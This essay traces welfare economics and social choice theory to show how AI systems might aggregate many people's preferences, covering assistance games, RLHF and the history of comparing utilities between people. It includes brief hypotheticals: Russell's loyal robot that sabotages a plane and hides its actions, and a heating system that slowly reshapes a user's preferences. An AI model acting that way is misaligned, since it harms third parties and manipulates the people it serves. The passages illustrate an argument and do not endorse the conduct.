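# Welfare economics and the aggregation of human preferences into objectives for AI

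## The problem of serving many people whose preferences are uncertain

An AI system that serves many people needs a way to combine what each of them wants into one objective it can act on. Economists and philosophers worked on this problem long before computers existed. Welfare economists judge whether one state of affairs is better than another for the people who live in it, for example whether a new tax leaves a population better off when some people gain and others lose. Social choice theorists study the procedures by which a group can reach a collective decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines that field broadly. The inputs may be votes, preferences or measures of welfare, and the output may be a winning candidate or a ranking of policies by how good they are for society. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen (1999) traced the two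 fields to different thinkers of the late eighteenth century. Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to add up the utilities of everyone in a community, inspired welfare economics, while Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked on voting, inspired social choice theory.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

AI researchers came to the problem by way of a simpler one, which involves a single person. In what the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model of AI, designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. If they leave something out, a capable machine pursues the objective anyway. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a household robot that has to feed hungry children, finds the refrigerator empty and notices the cat. Its objective covers the cat's nutritional value and omits the sentimental value. Russell proposes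 to build machines on three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes, ultimately, from human behaviour.

Russell uses both "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in full detail, and then to say which life is preferable. A preference in this sense covers everything a person might care about, including what happens to other people. Behaviour, in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), includes commands, requests, permissions and inaction as well as choices.

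Most of the safety benefit comes from the second principle. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to ask questions or heed a protest. An uncertain machine starts with a probability distribution over what a person might want and updates it with evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell compares this with how people infer what others want. An onlooker would presume that someone pressing buttons at a cash machine and taking the notes is withdrawing money, but would reconsider on seeing a film crew. Researchers call the formal version an assistance game. Its two players are a human who knows the payoffs and a robot that must maximise them without knowing what they are, so the robot would have reason to ask about the cat.

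### From one person to many

Russell's research centre at Berkeley, CHAI (2020), described the game with one human as also a model of the whole human race and its machines, provided that each side counts as a single block. The human race is not a single block, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the game to any number of principals (people whose preferences the robot has to serve) and allowed their payoffs to differ widely.

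Learning people's preferences more accurately does not settle what a machine should do when those preferences conflict. Russell points out that a machine could in principle keep a separate model of preferences for each of the billions of people on Earth. Even if every model were perfect, the machine would still have no basis for choosing between Alice and Bob when they want different things. Observation can supply the facts a machine lacks about a single principal, but a machine serving two principals also needs a way of trading one person's preferences off against the other's.

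Russell argues against avoiding this problem by having a robot consider only its owner's preferences, because such a robot would harm other people to satisfy them. In his example, Harriet has double-booked her wedding anniversary and a meeting with the secretary-general, so her loyal robot, Robbie, delays the secretary-general's plane by causing a computer malfunction. Russell thinks making Harriet legally liable for Robbie's actions would not help much, because a loyal robot would then take care to avoid detection. Much harmful conduct is also legal. Robbie would jump the queue at the supermarket, and would walk past a stranger having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting.

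A robot that cares about everyone equally has a different defect, which is that nobody would buy it. When Harriet comes home hungry, Robbie tells her to cook her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, but he doesn't specify how much. For the general case, he provisionally assumes that the machine should treat everyone equally. That instruction is definite only if there is some way to measure what each person stands to gain or lose.

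### Rankings, utilities and rules for groups

The least a machine could know about a person is her preference ranking, which gives the order in which she places the options but not how much she prefers one to another. Social choice theorists traditionally assumed only this information. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's work, the assumption let them avoid the hard question of comparing different people's utilities but left them unable to say anything worthwhile about inequality.

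A utility function assigns higher numbers to more preferred options. Ana, for example, likes option x best, then y, then z. If only her ranking matters, the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0 describe her preferences just as well as 1, 0.01 and 0. To give the sizes of the numbers a meaning, economists look at choices between lotteries.

- Set the utility of x at 1 and the utility of z at 0.
- Offer Ana a choice between y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise.
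- Vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, the utility of y is 0.6.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this works in general. If a person's preferences among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The resulting utility is cardinal, which means that its differences can be compared in size. By Ana's numbers, the step from z up to y is one and a half times as large as the step from y up to x.

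The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, however. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by 20 and add 10, they become 30 for x, 22 for y and 10 for z. A lottery with a 0.6 chance of x now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22, which again equals the utility of y. The change preserves the order of all lotteries, because it multiplies every expected utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant. Temperature scales work similarly. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but if today's rise was twice yesterday's in Celsius, it was also twice yesterday's in Fahrenheit.

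A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a group using information about its members' preferences or welfare. One such rule ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utilities, and another ranks them by Harriet's preferences alone. Almost everyone who works on such rules accepts some form of the unanimity condition, also called the Pareto condition, which requires the group ranking to place one option above another if everyone prefers it. This is a modest requirement, and it doesn't apply when two people disagree about which option is better.

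### Three people and three options

Ana shares a house with Ben and Chloe, and an AI system controls the heating. Option x is warm, y is mild and z is cool. Suppose the system has already learned everyone's cardinal utilities, with each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Ana and Ben like warmth, but Chloe likes the cold. She is indifferent between a mild house and an even chance of a cool or a warm one. The system multiplies Chloe's utilities by a weight, w, and then adds up everyone's.

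| | x (warm) | y (mild) | z (cool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total, Chloe's weight = w** | 2 | 1.2 + 0.5w | w |
| Total if w = 1 | **2** | 1.7 | 1 |
| Total if w = 2 | 2 | **2.2** | 2 |
| Total if w = 3 | 2 | 2.7 | **3** |

Chloe disagrees with Ana and Ben about every pair of options, so unanimity doesn't rank any option above another. It could only rule out an option that all three consider worse than another, such as a broken boiler that gave Ana and Ben 0.5 each and Chloe 0.4, which everyone would rank below y.

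The weight w determines which option the system should choose. Option x beats y when 2 > 1.2 + 0.5w, which means w is below 1.6. Option y beats z when 1.2 + 0.5w > w, which means w is below 2.4. So the system should choose x if w is below 1.6, y if w is between 1.6 and 2.4, and z if w is above 2.4. Options x and y tie at 1.6, and y and z tie at 2.4.

The choices of Ana, Ben and Chloe don't determine w. If Chloe's utilities are written as 0, 1.5 and 3 instead of 0, 0.5 and 1, they describe exactly the same choices among options and lotteries, including the even gamble. But a system that gives everyone equal weight then picks z instead of x, because tripling her utilities has the same effect as tripling her weight. A machine could watch Chloe for a lifetime and grow more confident that her utility for y is halfway between the other two, without learning anything about w. Russell makes the same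 point with an example in which Alice will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, whether she values the pinprick at −1 and the lollipop at +1 or values them at −1000 and +1000.

This is hard to reconcile with the third principle. Russell defends learning from behaviour partly by arguing that a preference that affects no choice, actual or hypothetical, is probably not a real preference. The overall scale of Chloe's utilities affects none of her choices, so by the same standard one might conclude that there is no such scale. Lionel Robbins and other economists of the 1930s did reject comparisons of utility between people as unscientific. Russell suspects that these comparisons are meaningful and that people's scales seldom differ by very large factors, so a machine could start from a reasonable guess and refine it, perhaps with help from neuroscience. Even if he is right, modest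 factors can change the outcome. In the shared house, a weight of 1.5 gives Chloe her least preferred option and a weight of 2.5 gives her her favourite.

### What a builder has to decide

Developers of language models already combine people's preferences, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see a prompt with two answers from the model and pick the better one. Developers collect many of these comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer A a score r(A). They usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73 per cent. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from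 the starting model.

RLHF is consistent with Russell's third principle, since its information about preferences comes from what people choose. But in standard RLHF, developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons together, without modeling Ana's and Chloe's preferences separately. The model's score is an aggregate objective, a single objective that combines many people's preferences. It trades some people's preferences off against others', even if nobody on the project chose how to weight them.

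Picking a weight is also only one of the choices involved. Lecture slides from an AI course at UC Berkeley list several others as continuing research, among them future people, incentives for honesty, differences of belief, and envy and sadism. Anyone who builds an aggregate objective has to decide, openly or by default:

- **Whose preferences count.** The passengers on the secretary-general's plane never used Robbie, and some of the people whom a long-lived system affects are not yet born.
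- **What counts as a person's interest.** It might be what she chooses, what she would choose if she knew more, or how well her life goes. If Ben would enjoy seeing Chloe shiver, the builder must also decide whether that enjoyment goes into the total.
- **How much information to ask for.** Rankings are easy to give. Strength of preference takes lotteries or something like them.
- **How to put different people's utilities on one scale.** In the shared house, this is the choice of w.
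- **Which rule to apply once the utilities are comparable.** Adding is one rule. Another looks only at whoever does worst under each option, and it selects y at any positive weight, because x leaves Chloe with 0 and z leaves Ana and Ben with 0.
- **How to treat risk and disagreement about facts.** Chloe may want the house cool because she expects a heatwave that Ana does not expect.
- **What to do while the answers are uncertain.** If w could be 1 or 3, the system can act on an average, ask, or leave the thermostat alone.
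- **How to collect the preferences.** If Chloe learns that strong feelings count for more, she has a reason to exaggerate hers.
- **How to test the finished objective, and who may change it when it fails.**

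## Why economists set the question aside and who took it up again

Until the 1930s, many economists thought it was their job to answer questions like how much weight to give Chloe. By the end of the century most had stopped discussing such questions, although they still recommended policies that help some people and hurt others. Some people blame a philosophy of science that made comparisons between people look meaningless, while others blame a theorem by the American economist Kenneth Arrow that made the whole project look hopeless. Economists may also have simply found tools that seemed to need no comparisons, or built models in which nobody's interests conflict. These explanations imply different dates for the decline, so we can roughly test them against the history.

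### What Robbins objected to

Economists in the utilitarian tradition argued that an extra pound matters less to a person the more pounds she already has, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction, as long as the transfer doesn't do much damage to production. Arthur Pigou of Cambridge set out this kind of economics most fully in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), where he judged the distribution of income as well as its total. The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin, in *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?*, cautions that Pigou never said clearly what he wanted to maximise, and that the usual reading of him as a utilitarian should be re-examined.

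Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, saw that the argument draws a conclusion about two people from a premise about one person at two levels of wealth. Chloe may get less from her thousandth pound than from her first and still get more from her thousandth than Ana gets from her tenth. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Robbins therefore assigned comparisons between people to ethics. In a 1938 article he traced his doubts to a story about a Brahmin who, when Bentham's principle was explained to him, replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. In the shared-house example, this would be a claim to a weight of 10. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could not see how to refute him by the methods that settle disputes about facts.

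Robbins claimed less than many of his readers supposed. In *Economics as a Moral Science* (2009), the British economist Anthony Atkinson quotes the same 1938 article, in which Robbins described his own attitude to political questions as "provisional utilitarianism". He counted each person as one and asked which policy led to the greatest happiness. He thought economists could do this too, provided they admitted that the equal counting came from ethics. Robbins wanted them to keep disagreements about how markets work separate from disagreements about values. Atkinson illustrates this distinction with a French tax on fish that paid for compensating fishermen when diesel became expensive. A critic might say that the fishermen would end up bearing the tax themselves, which is a claim about markets, or that they didn't deserve special help, which is a claim about values.

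The American economist Paul Samuelson accepted the distinction in 1947, but he thought welfare economists could still legitimately work out the consequences of various value judgements, including ones they did not share.

### Economics without comparisons

Meanwhile, economists were discovering that people's preference rankings were enough to explain what they buy. Suppose Ana ranks baskets of bread and cheese by multiplying the quantity of one by the quantity of the other. She will spend half her budget on each. If we square the product, or take its logarithm, her ranking stays the same and she buys the same things. In 1934, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of demand using only preference rankings. Samuelson went further and held that an assumption is meaningless if it places no restriction on observable data.

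That left welfare economists with the unanimity condition, which settles few cases because almost any reform hurts somebody. The repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, a standard example in these debates, made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks each proposed a test that did not involve weighing the consumers' gain against the landlords' loss. Both tests rely on hypothetical payments that nobody has to make. Kaldor's test counts a change as an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. Hicks's test counts it as an improvement if the losers could not afford to bribe the gainers to give it up.

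Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. Suppose Ana and Chloe must choose between two delivery contracts. The wood contract brings 10 sacks of firewood and 4 blocks of ice, and the ice contract brings 4 sacks and 10 blocks. Each contract also fixes who gets what. Ana values one sack of wood as much as two blocks of ice, so we can score her bundles as 2 × wood + ice. Chloe's tastes are the reverse, so we can score hers as wood + 2 × ice. The scores only rank each woman's own bundles, and we never compare Ana's score with Chloe's.

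| | Ana has | Ana's score | Chloe has | Chloe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood contract | 3 wood | 6 | 7 wood, 4 ice | 15 |
| Ice contract | 4 wood, 7 ice | 15 | 3 ice | 6 |
| Ice contract, if Ana gave Chloe 5 ice | 4 wood, 2 ice | 10 | 8 ice | 16 |
| Wood contract, if Chloe gave Ana 5 wood | 8 wood | 16 | 2 wood, 4 ice | 10 |

In a switch from the wood contract to the ice contract, Ana gains and Chloe loses. But Ana could give Chloe five blocks of ice, which would leave Ana with 10 instead of 6 and Chloe with 16 instead of 15, so the switch passes Kaldor's test. The switch from ice to wood passes too. Chloe gains, and she could give Ana five sacks of wood, which would leave Chloe with 10 instead of 6 and Ana with 16 instead of 15. Hicks's test rejects both switches, because in each case the loser could bribe the gainer not to switch. Scitovsky suggested requiring a change to pass both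 tests. Neither switch does, so his rule doesn't rank the two contracts.

Another, more basic objection is that Ana's ability to compensate Chloe does not help Chloe unless Ana actually does it. If Ana never hands over the ice, Chloe ends up with 6 instead of 15.

Economists nevertheless kept using the idea in cost–benefit analysis, as Charles Manski (2025) describes in *What is the General Welfare?* Analysts add up what people would pay for a change, subtract what others would pay to prevent it, and recommend the change if the result is positive. The usual defence is that the winners could, in principle, compensate the losers. But adding dollars gives more weight to people who have more of them. Manski cites an acknowledgment in a review of criminal-justice research that such a calculation would move police from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one, because rich households will pay more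 for safety.

The same thing can happen in the shared house. Suppose Chloe is the richest of the three and would pay up to $100 to have the house cool instead of warm, while Ana and Ben would each pay up to $50 for the opposite. If what each would pay is proportional to their utilities in the original table, the mild house is worth $110 in total, and the warm and cool houses are worth $100 each. Adding dollars gives Chloe's utilities twice the weight of Ana's or Ben's. Nobody chose that weight, and anyone who thinks the three should count equally on the original scale would choose the warm house.

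### A function with no fixed shape

In 1938, Abram Bergson instead wrote down a function for the welfare of a whole community that depended on how much each person consumed and how much work each did. He assumed little more than that welfare rises if one person gains and nobody loses. According to Mongin, this was enough to derive the conditions for an optimum that economists already knew. One such condition is that any two people must be willing to swap one good for another at the same rate, because otherwise both could gain by trading. Economists often write the function as W(U₁, U₂, …), where each U is one person's utility.

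Samuelson made the function famous in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). He let it express any ethical view, including that of a benevolent despot, a misanthrope or God. In the shared house, one Bergson–Samuelson function ranks the warm option higher and another ranks the cool one higher, and the theory provides no way to decide which is right. Marc Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, call the function useless for policy decisions for this reason.

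Arrow's objection was more drastic. In 1950 he proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, and he concluded that nobody could construct a Bergson function. Bergson, Samuelson and Ian Little replied that the theorem did not apply to their subject. Samuelson argued that Arrow wanted a rule that would work for every possible set of individual rankings, whereas a real society has to deal only with its own.

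Fleurbaey and Mongin think this reply missed the point, since Samuelson also wanted every society to be able to have such a function. In their view, the real difference was that Arrow required consistency between one set of people's rankings and another. His independence condition requires the group's ranking of two options to stay the same when people change their minds only about other options. The definition of a Bergson–Samuelson function doesn't require this.

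Samuelson's reply was also challenged. In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, proved an impossibility theorem for a society with a single set of rankings. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires the group to treat any two pairs of options alike if people's preferences over them follow the same pattern. Samuelson answered with an example in which 100 chocolates are divided between two people who each want as many as possible. If the first person has all 100, it seems fair to give one to the second. The first person prefers to keep it, the second prefers to receive it, and the group sides with the second. But every choice between two divisions follows the same pattern, so neutrality requires the group to side with the second person every time, until she has all 100. Samuelson thought neutrality was so close to assuming a dictator that the theorem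 proved very little.

Samuelson seems to have had the better argument in this exchange, but most economists came away believing he had lost. Fleurbaey and Mongin suggest 1976–79 as the date of welfare economics' "official death", though they argue that the death never happened. The theorems do not undermine the Bergson–Samuelson function, and one can build sensible functions of this kind using only people's preferences over bundles of goods. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed one way to do this in 1978, which is to find what fraction of some fixed bundle each person would consider just as good as what she has, and then try to make those fractions equal.

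The two main opponents, Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson, also changed their positions, though few economists outside the field seem to have noticed. David Pearce (2021) describes the changes in *Individual and Social Welfare*, drawing on Herrade Igersheim's 2019 history of the controversy. By 1983 Arrow agreed that rumours of his theorem having made Bergson's function impossible were "quite confused". In 1987 Samuelson, who had defended the independence condition for decades, conceded that reasonable ethical judgements violate it.

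### What the dates suggest

Welfare economics grew in the years after Robbins and Arrow wrote, so their work is unlikely to have caused its decline. Atkinson points to a survey of the years 1939 to 1959 that lists more than 60 articles on welfare criteria, by Hicks, Kaldor, Pigou and Samuelson among others. Three important books of the 1950s began as doctoral theses, which suggests that the subject was attracting able young economists. As late as 1971, the foreword to a textbook described welfare economics as "back in fashion". Atkinson puts the high point in the 1960s and says that there was little activity from 1970.

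By that reckoning, Robbins's attack came more than thirty years before the decline and Arrow's theorem almost twenty. The theorems of 1976 came after the decline had begun, so they can't have started it, though they may have discouraged anyone from reversing it. Scitovsky exposed a contradiction in Kaldor's compensation test within two years, yet economists went on relying on the same idea for the rest of the century. Since they kept that idea after a clear refutation, they probably did not abandon a whole subject because of a theorem whose relevance was in dispute.

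Pearce defends a slower version of the story. He blames logical positivism, a philosophy popular in the 1920s whose adherents held that a statement means something only if observation can verify it. He argues that Samuelson and Arrow took from it the idea that there is nothing to know about a person's welfare beyond her preference ranking, which made the independence condition seem like common sense. Arrow used that condition to prove his impossibility theorem, which, in Pearce's account, convinced most economists that the subject was a dead end.

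Pearce uses an example about five children to show what the positivist standard leaves out. Four of them prefer x to y and one prefers y to x, so he would choose x. Then he learns that x gives the four children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, while the fifth child has a fatal illness that can be treated only under y. He changes his mind at once, though no child's ranking has changed.

The example is a good argument against using rankings alone, but it doesn't show why economists stopped discussing welfare. On that question, Pearce relies mainly on the writings of Arrow and Samuelson and on textbooks. Gregory Mankiw calls Arrow's theorem "deep and disturbing" in his introductory text, and David Kreps writes in his graduate text that modern social choice theory begins and "in some senses ends" with it. These passages show what students learned about the theorem, but they are weaker evidence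 of why their teachers were working on other things.

The positivist explanation also doesn't fit very well with the fact that economists kept making comparisons between people. If they had really believed these comparisons were meaningless, they would have stopped. In *The Restoration of Welfare Economics* (2011), Atkinson examined the 65 articles in the regular 2009 issues of the *American Economic Review*. He found that 20 contained welfare analyses and none dealt with the criteria for judging welfare. Typically, the articles with welfare analyses stated a social welfare function, such as the expected sum of lifetime utilities, gave little or no reason for choosing it, and then described their model in detail. In a similar earlier count, he found no article on welfare criteria among 46 in the 2006 *Economic Journal*. Two volumes are a small sample, and Atkinson gives no matching count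 for the same journals in the 1950s, but his counts suggest that economists kept comparing people and stopped arguing about how to do it.

Atkinson identifies several ways in which they managed this:

- **Assuming that interests don't conflict.** Many models of the whole economy contain only identical households, so a policy is good if it helps the "representative" household. Such a model could not describe the quarrel over the Corn Laws, or the shared house.
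- **Assuming that everyone accepts utilitarianism.** In his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Robert Lucas described adding up everyone's gains and losses as "the general logic of quantitative welfare analysis", and he saw no need to defend it.
- **Recommending only changes that hurt nobody.** This is safe, but it rarely applies. Amartya Sen's example is that if saving Rome from the fire would have made Nero feel worse, the unanimity condition can't tell us that letting it burn was a mistake.
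- **Dividing the labour.** Economists work out what is possible and leave the choice to philosophers, politicians or voters. Atkinson doubts that many politicians would recognise the welfare functions in the journals as their own.

Assumptions of this kind can greatly affect a model's results without anyone noticing. Some models treat each family as a single household that lives for ever and discounts the future, so the choice of discount rate determines how much weight people born at different times receive. In 1987 Lucas used a discount rate of 5 per cent for utility. Atkinson calculated in 2008 that, at this rate, utility in 2025 would count for less than half as much as the same amount in 2008. At the 0.1 per cent rate used in the Stern Review of climate economics, it would count for about 98 per cent as much.

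The tools and models match the timing better than the philosophy or the theorems do. In *Is it time to reboot welfare economics?*, Coyle, Fabian and colleagues (2023) say that efficiency has dominated applied economics since the 1980s, with encouragement from Chicago economists such as Arnold Harberger, and that many economists came to regard it as an objective measure. They suspect that welfare economics faded because most economists were indifferent to it, not because of any particular criticism. That seems right to me as a description of most economists, and Pearce's diagnosis helps explain their indifference. A generation trained to distrust comparisons of welfare would naturally welcome a method that seemed to do without them. Anyone who wondered about the foundations could read in a textbook that Arrow had shown the problem was insoluble.

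### The work that never stopped

Some economists kept working on the question. In 1970 Sen published *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, and he and others then studied what becomes possible when a rule for combining preferences can use more information than rankings. Their specialist journal, *Social Choice and Welfare*, has appeared since 1984, and Coyle and colleagues describe it as still lively. According to Mongin's history, welfare economics split in two at about this time. Social choice theorists took over the abstract study of rules, and specialists in public economics took over taxes and market failures. Research on inequality and poverty developed separately from both.

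Public economists could not avoid comparing people's welfare, because a tax takes money from some and gives it to others. In 1971 James Mirrlees asked what income tax would maximise the sum of utilities in a population whose members have the same tastes but differ in their ability to earn. If the government could observe ability directly, the best utilitarian plan would in effect enslave the most able workers to feed everyone else, as Coyle and colleagues point out. They doubt that many students are ever asked whether such an outcome deserves to be called ideal.

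Governments kept weighing gains and losses too. The British Treasury's *Green Book* and the American government's Circular A-4 both give officials instructions for cost–benefit analysis. So economists never stopped comparing gains and losses between people, and a minority kept working on the theory behind such comparisons, but the economists who relied on them in practice largely stopped discussing it.

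### Who took it up again

Economists have begun to return to the subject, mostly for reasons other than AI. Atkinson called for a revival in 2001. When the journal *Fiscal Studies* held a symposium on the question in 2023, Coyle and colleagues named climate change, inequality, the pandemic and the power of large companies among the reasons for it. They added that AI made the task more urgent, because governments and firms were using systems that maximise an objective function to help make decisions about criminal justice, hiring and welfare benefits. But they gave AI only one paragraph and climate change several. Manski starts from the US Constitution's promise to promote the general welfare, which the document never defines.

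Computer scientists have made the connection with AI directly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers who train language models on human judgements face old questions about whose judgements to collect and how to combine them. Researchers in computational social choice, who study voting and similar procedures with the methods of computer science, had held regular workshops since 2006, but Conitzer and colleagues found little work connecting their field to the alignment of modern AI systems. Their paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Its twelve authors, including Russell, are mainly computer scientists and philosophers. None lists an economics department as an affiliation, although one has a second post at a centre for economic studies.

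The literature has grown quickly since then. By June 2026 it was large enough for a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). The Berkeley meeting became a workshop series called SC4AI, and the fifth workshop will take place in Montréal in February 2027. Three of its four organisers also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so some of this activity is the continued work of a small group. Established specialists in social choice have also taken an interest. The Online Social Choice and Welfare Seminar has hosted a talk by Daniel Halpern on what to do when people disagree about which of a language model's answers is better.

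Universities now teach the two subjects together. Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) covers RLHF and assistance games. One of its eighteen sessions covers Arrow's theorem and the Borda rule, a voting method that awards points for each place in a ranking. In a lecture plan from the accompanying textbook, *Aggregation* allots twenty minutes to Arrow's theorem and a related result on strategic voting, then ten to their implications for AI. Northwestern University's *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment* is a doctoral course built around recent machine-learning papers, and MIT's *AI Alignment* includes fairness and welfare objectives alongside political theory.

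Some economists, including Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, have written about alignment. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish between aligning a system with its operator and aligning it with society. Reddy reports in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* that they deny Arrow's theorem is a reason to give up on aligning AI with society. These individual contributions are weak evidence that AI has changed what most economists work on. Its clearer effect has been to bring computer scientists to social choice theory. Much of what they have borrowed so far concerns voting and rankings, partly because rankings and pairwise choices are the data they have. They have given less attention to how much one person's gain should count against another's loss, the question Robbins left to ethics.

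## Deciding what counts as a person's interest

We have to define a gain before we can decide how much Chloe's gain should count against Ana's loss. The numbers for the shared house came from choices between options and lotteries. A builder could instead ask Chloe what she wants, work out what she would want if she knew more, measure how she feels, or look at what she is able to do. These measures need different data and can produce different results for the same person.

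| Measure | What the system has to find out about Chloe |
|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | Which temperatures she sets, and which others she could have set |
| Stated preferences | Her answers to questions about temperatures |
| Informed preferences | What she believes, what is true, and what she would want if she knew it |
| Experienced happiness | How she feels from moment to moment at each temperature |
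| Capabilities | What she is able to do at each temperature, such as sleep, work or have visitors |

### Choices

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, gives two advantages of revealed preferences: a machine can observe behaviour, and welfare economists have long studied the method. But inferring a preference from a choice requires a theory of how people choose. AI researchers mostly use Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula developers use to fit reward models.

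This model assumes that people make only random mistakes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that real mistakes are often systematic. For example, people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and settle for options that are good enough. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a machine can go badly wrong if it doesn't know which mistakes Chloe makes. In the formula above, reversing the signs of both β and U leaves βU unchanged, so a Chloe who loves the cold and usually gets what she wants behaves exactly like a Chloe who hates the cold and reliably picks what is worst for her. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. The machine could then learn from Chloe's mistakes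 without supposing that she is perverse, and would give more weight to decisions she had thought about for longer.

Addiction is the standard example of choices being a poor guide to a person's interests. Someone who opens an app eighty times a day reveals a strong preference for it, even if she has been trying to give it up. *Better AI and Institutions via Thick Models of Choice* attributes addiction-like behaviour to social media platforms learning to manipulate engagement. *Related Academic Work*, a set of research notes, gives a less obvious example. A company can make people need its product for something they used to do without it, such as a car for getting to work. Buying the car shows that a person prefers it to losing her job, but not that she is better off than before everyone had to drive.

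An AI system could also change what people choose. Suppose the heating system warms the house by a fraction of a degree each week until Chloe gets used to it and starts choosing warmth herself. Her revealed preferences now match Ana's and Ben's, and the system satisfies all of them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that fitting AI to observed behaviour can also introduce statistical biases.

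Economists are still asking whether people's choices are enough to establish their interests. Gans and Holden (2026) pose the question in the title of a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) argues that a human always chooses a machine-learning system's objective, and that people who rate a model's outputs impose their own judgement on it. If so, choice data alone can't be enough, because somebody has to decide whose choices to record and how to interpret them.

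Choices may be enough for a system that has one user and affects nobody else, as long as that user has stable preferences, accurate beliefs and a view about every pair of options. With several people, they still leave w open. (Choice data can also help to check whether an AI agent follows its principal's preferences or its own, as Suleymanov (2026) proposes in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*.)

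### Answers to questions

People can state preferences about things they have never had a chance to choose. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in things such as income, longevity and working conditions. They asked which life each person would prefer for themselves, a question close to Russell's thought experiment with the two films. They also gave the pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and its choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choices did. We would expect this of any model that had learned what the average American prefers, because an average usually predicts an individual better than a random stranger does. But knowing the average does little to show how Chloe's preferences differ from Ana's.

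It is not clear whether people convey their preferences better by choosing or by explaining. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of products and books along with each user's past reviews. Without further training, it recommended items about as well as a standard method trained on around a million interactions. They attribute this to reviews mentioning characteristics that many items share, whereas a click records a single choice. But Ellis and Huang (2026) warn that an AI agent with no preferences of its own may still be misaligned, because the person it acts for can't fully articulate hers. Perhaps it is easier to say what was wrong with a novel one has just read than to list in advance everything an agent should care about. Cruz and colleagues also tested only how well each method predicted people's choices,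 not whether those choices were good for anyone.

Sometimes a person has no preference to report. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, by Nielsen and Rigotti, describes an experiment in which subjects could say that they were unable to rank two options, and about 40 per cent did so at least once. Subjects' choices became less consistent when the experimenters forced them to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either option, and she may not think them equally good. A system that forces people to choose may then treat their answers as preferences they already had.

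The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF are hard to classify. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice to revealed preference theory, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the comparisons stated preferences. The second label seems better, because raters usually don't have to live with the answer they choose. They also tend to answer narrow questions, such as which response follows the instructions more closely. A clear guide to hiding a drinking problem from one's family might rate highly on that question even if it is bad for the person who asked for it.

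### What a person would want if she knew more

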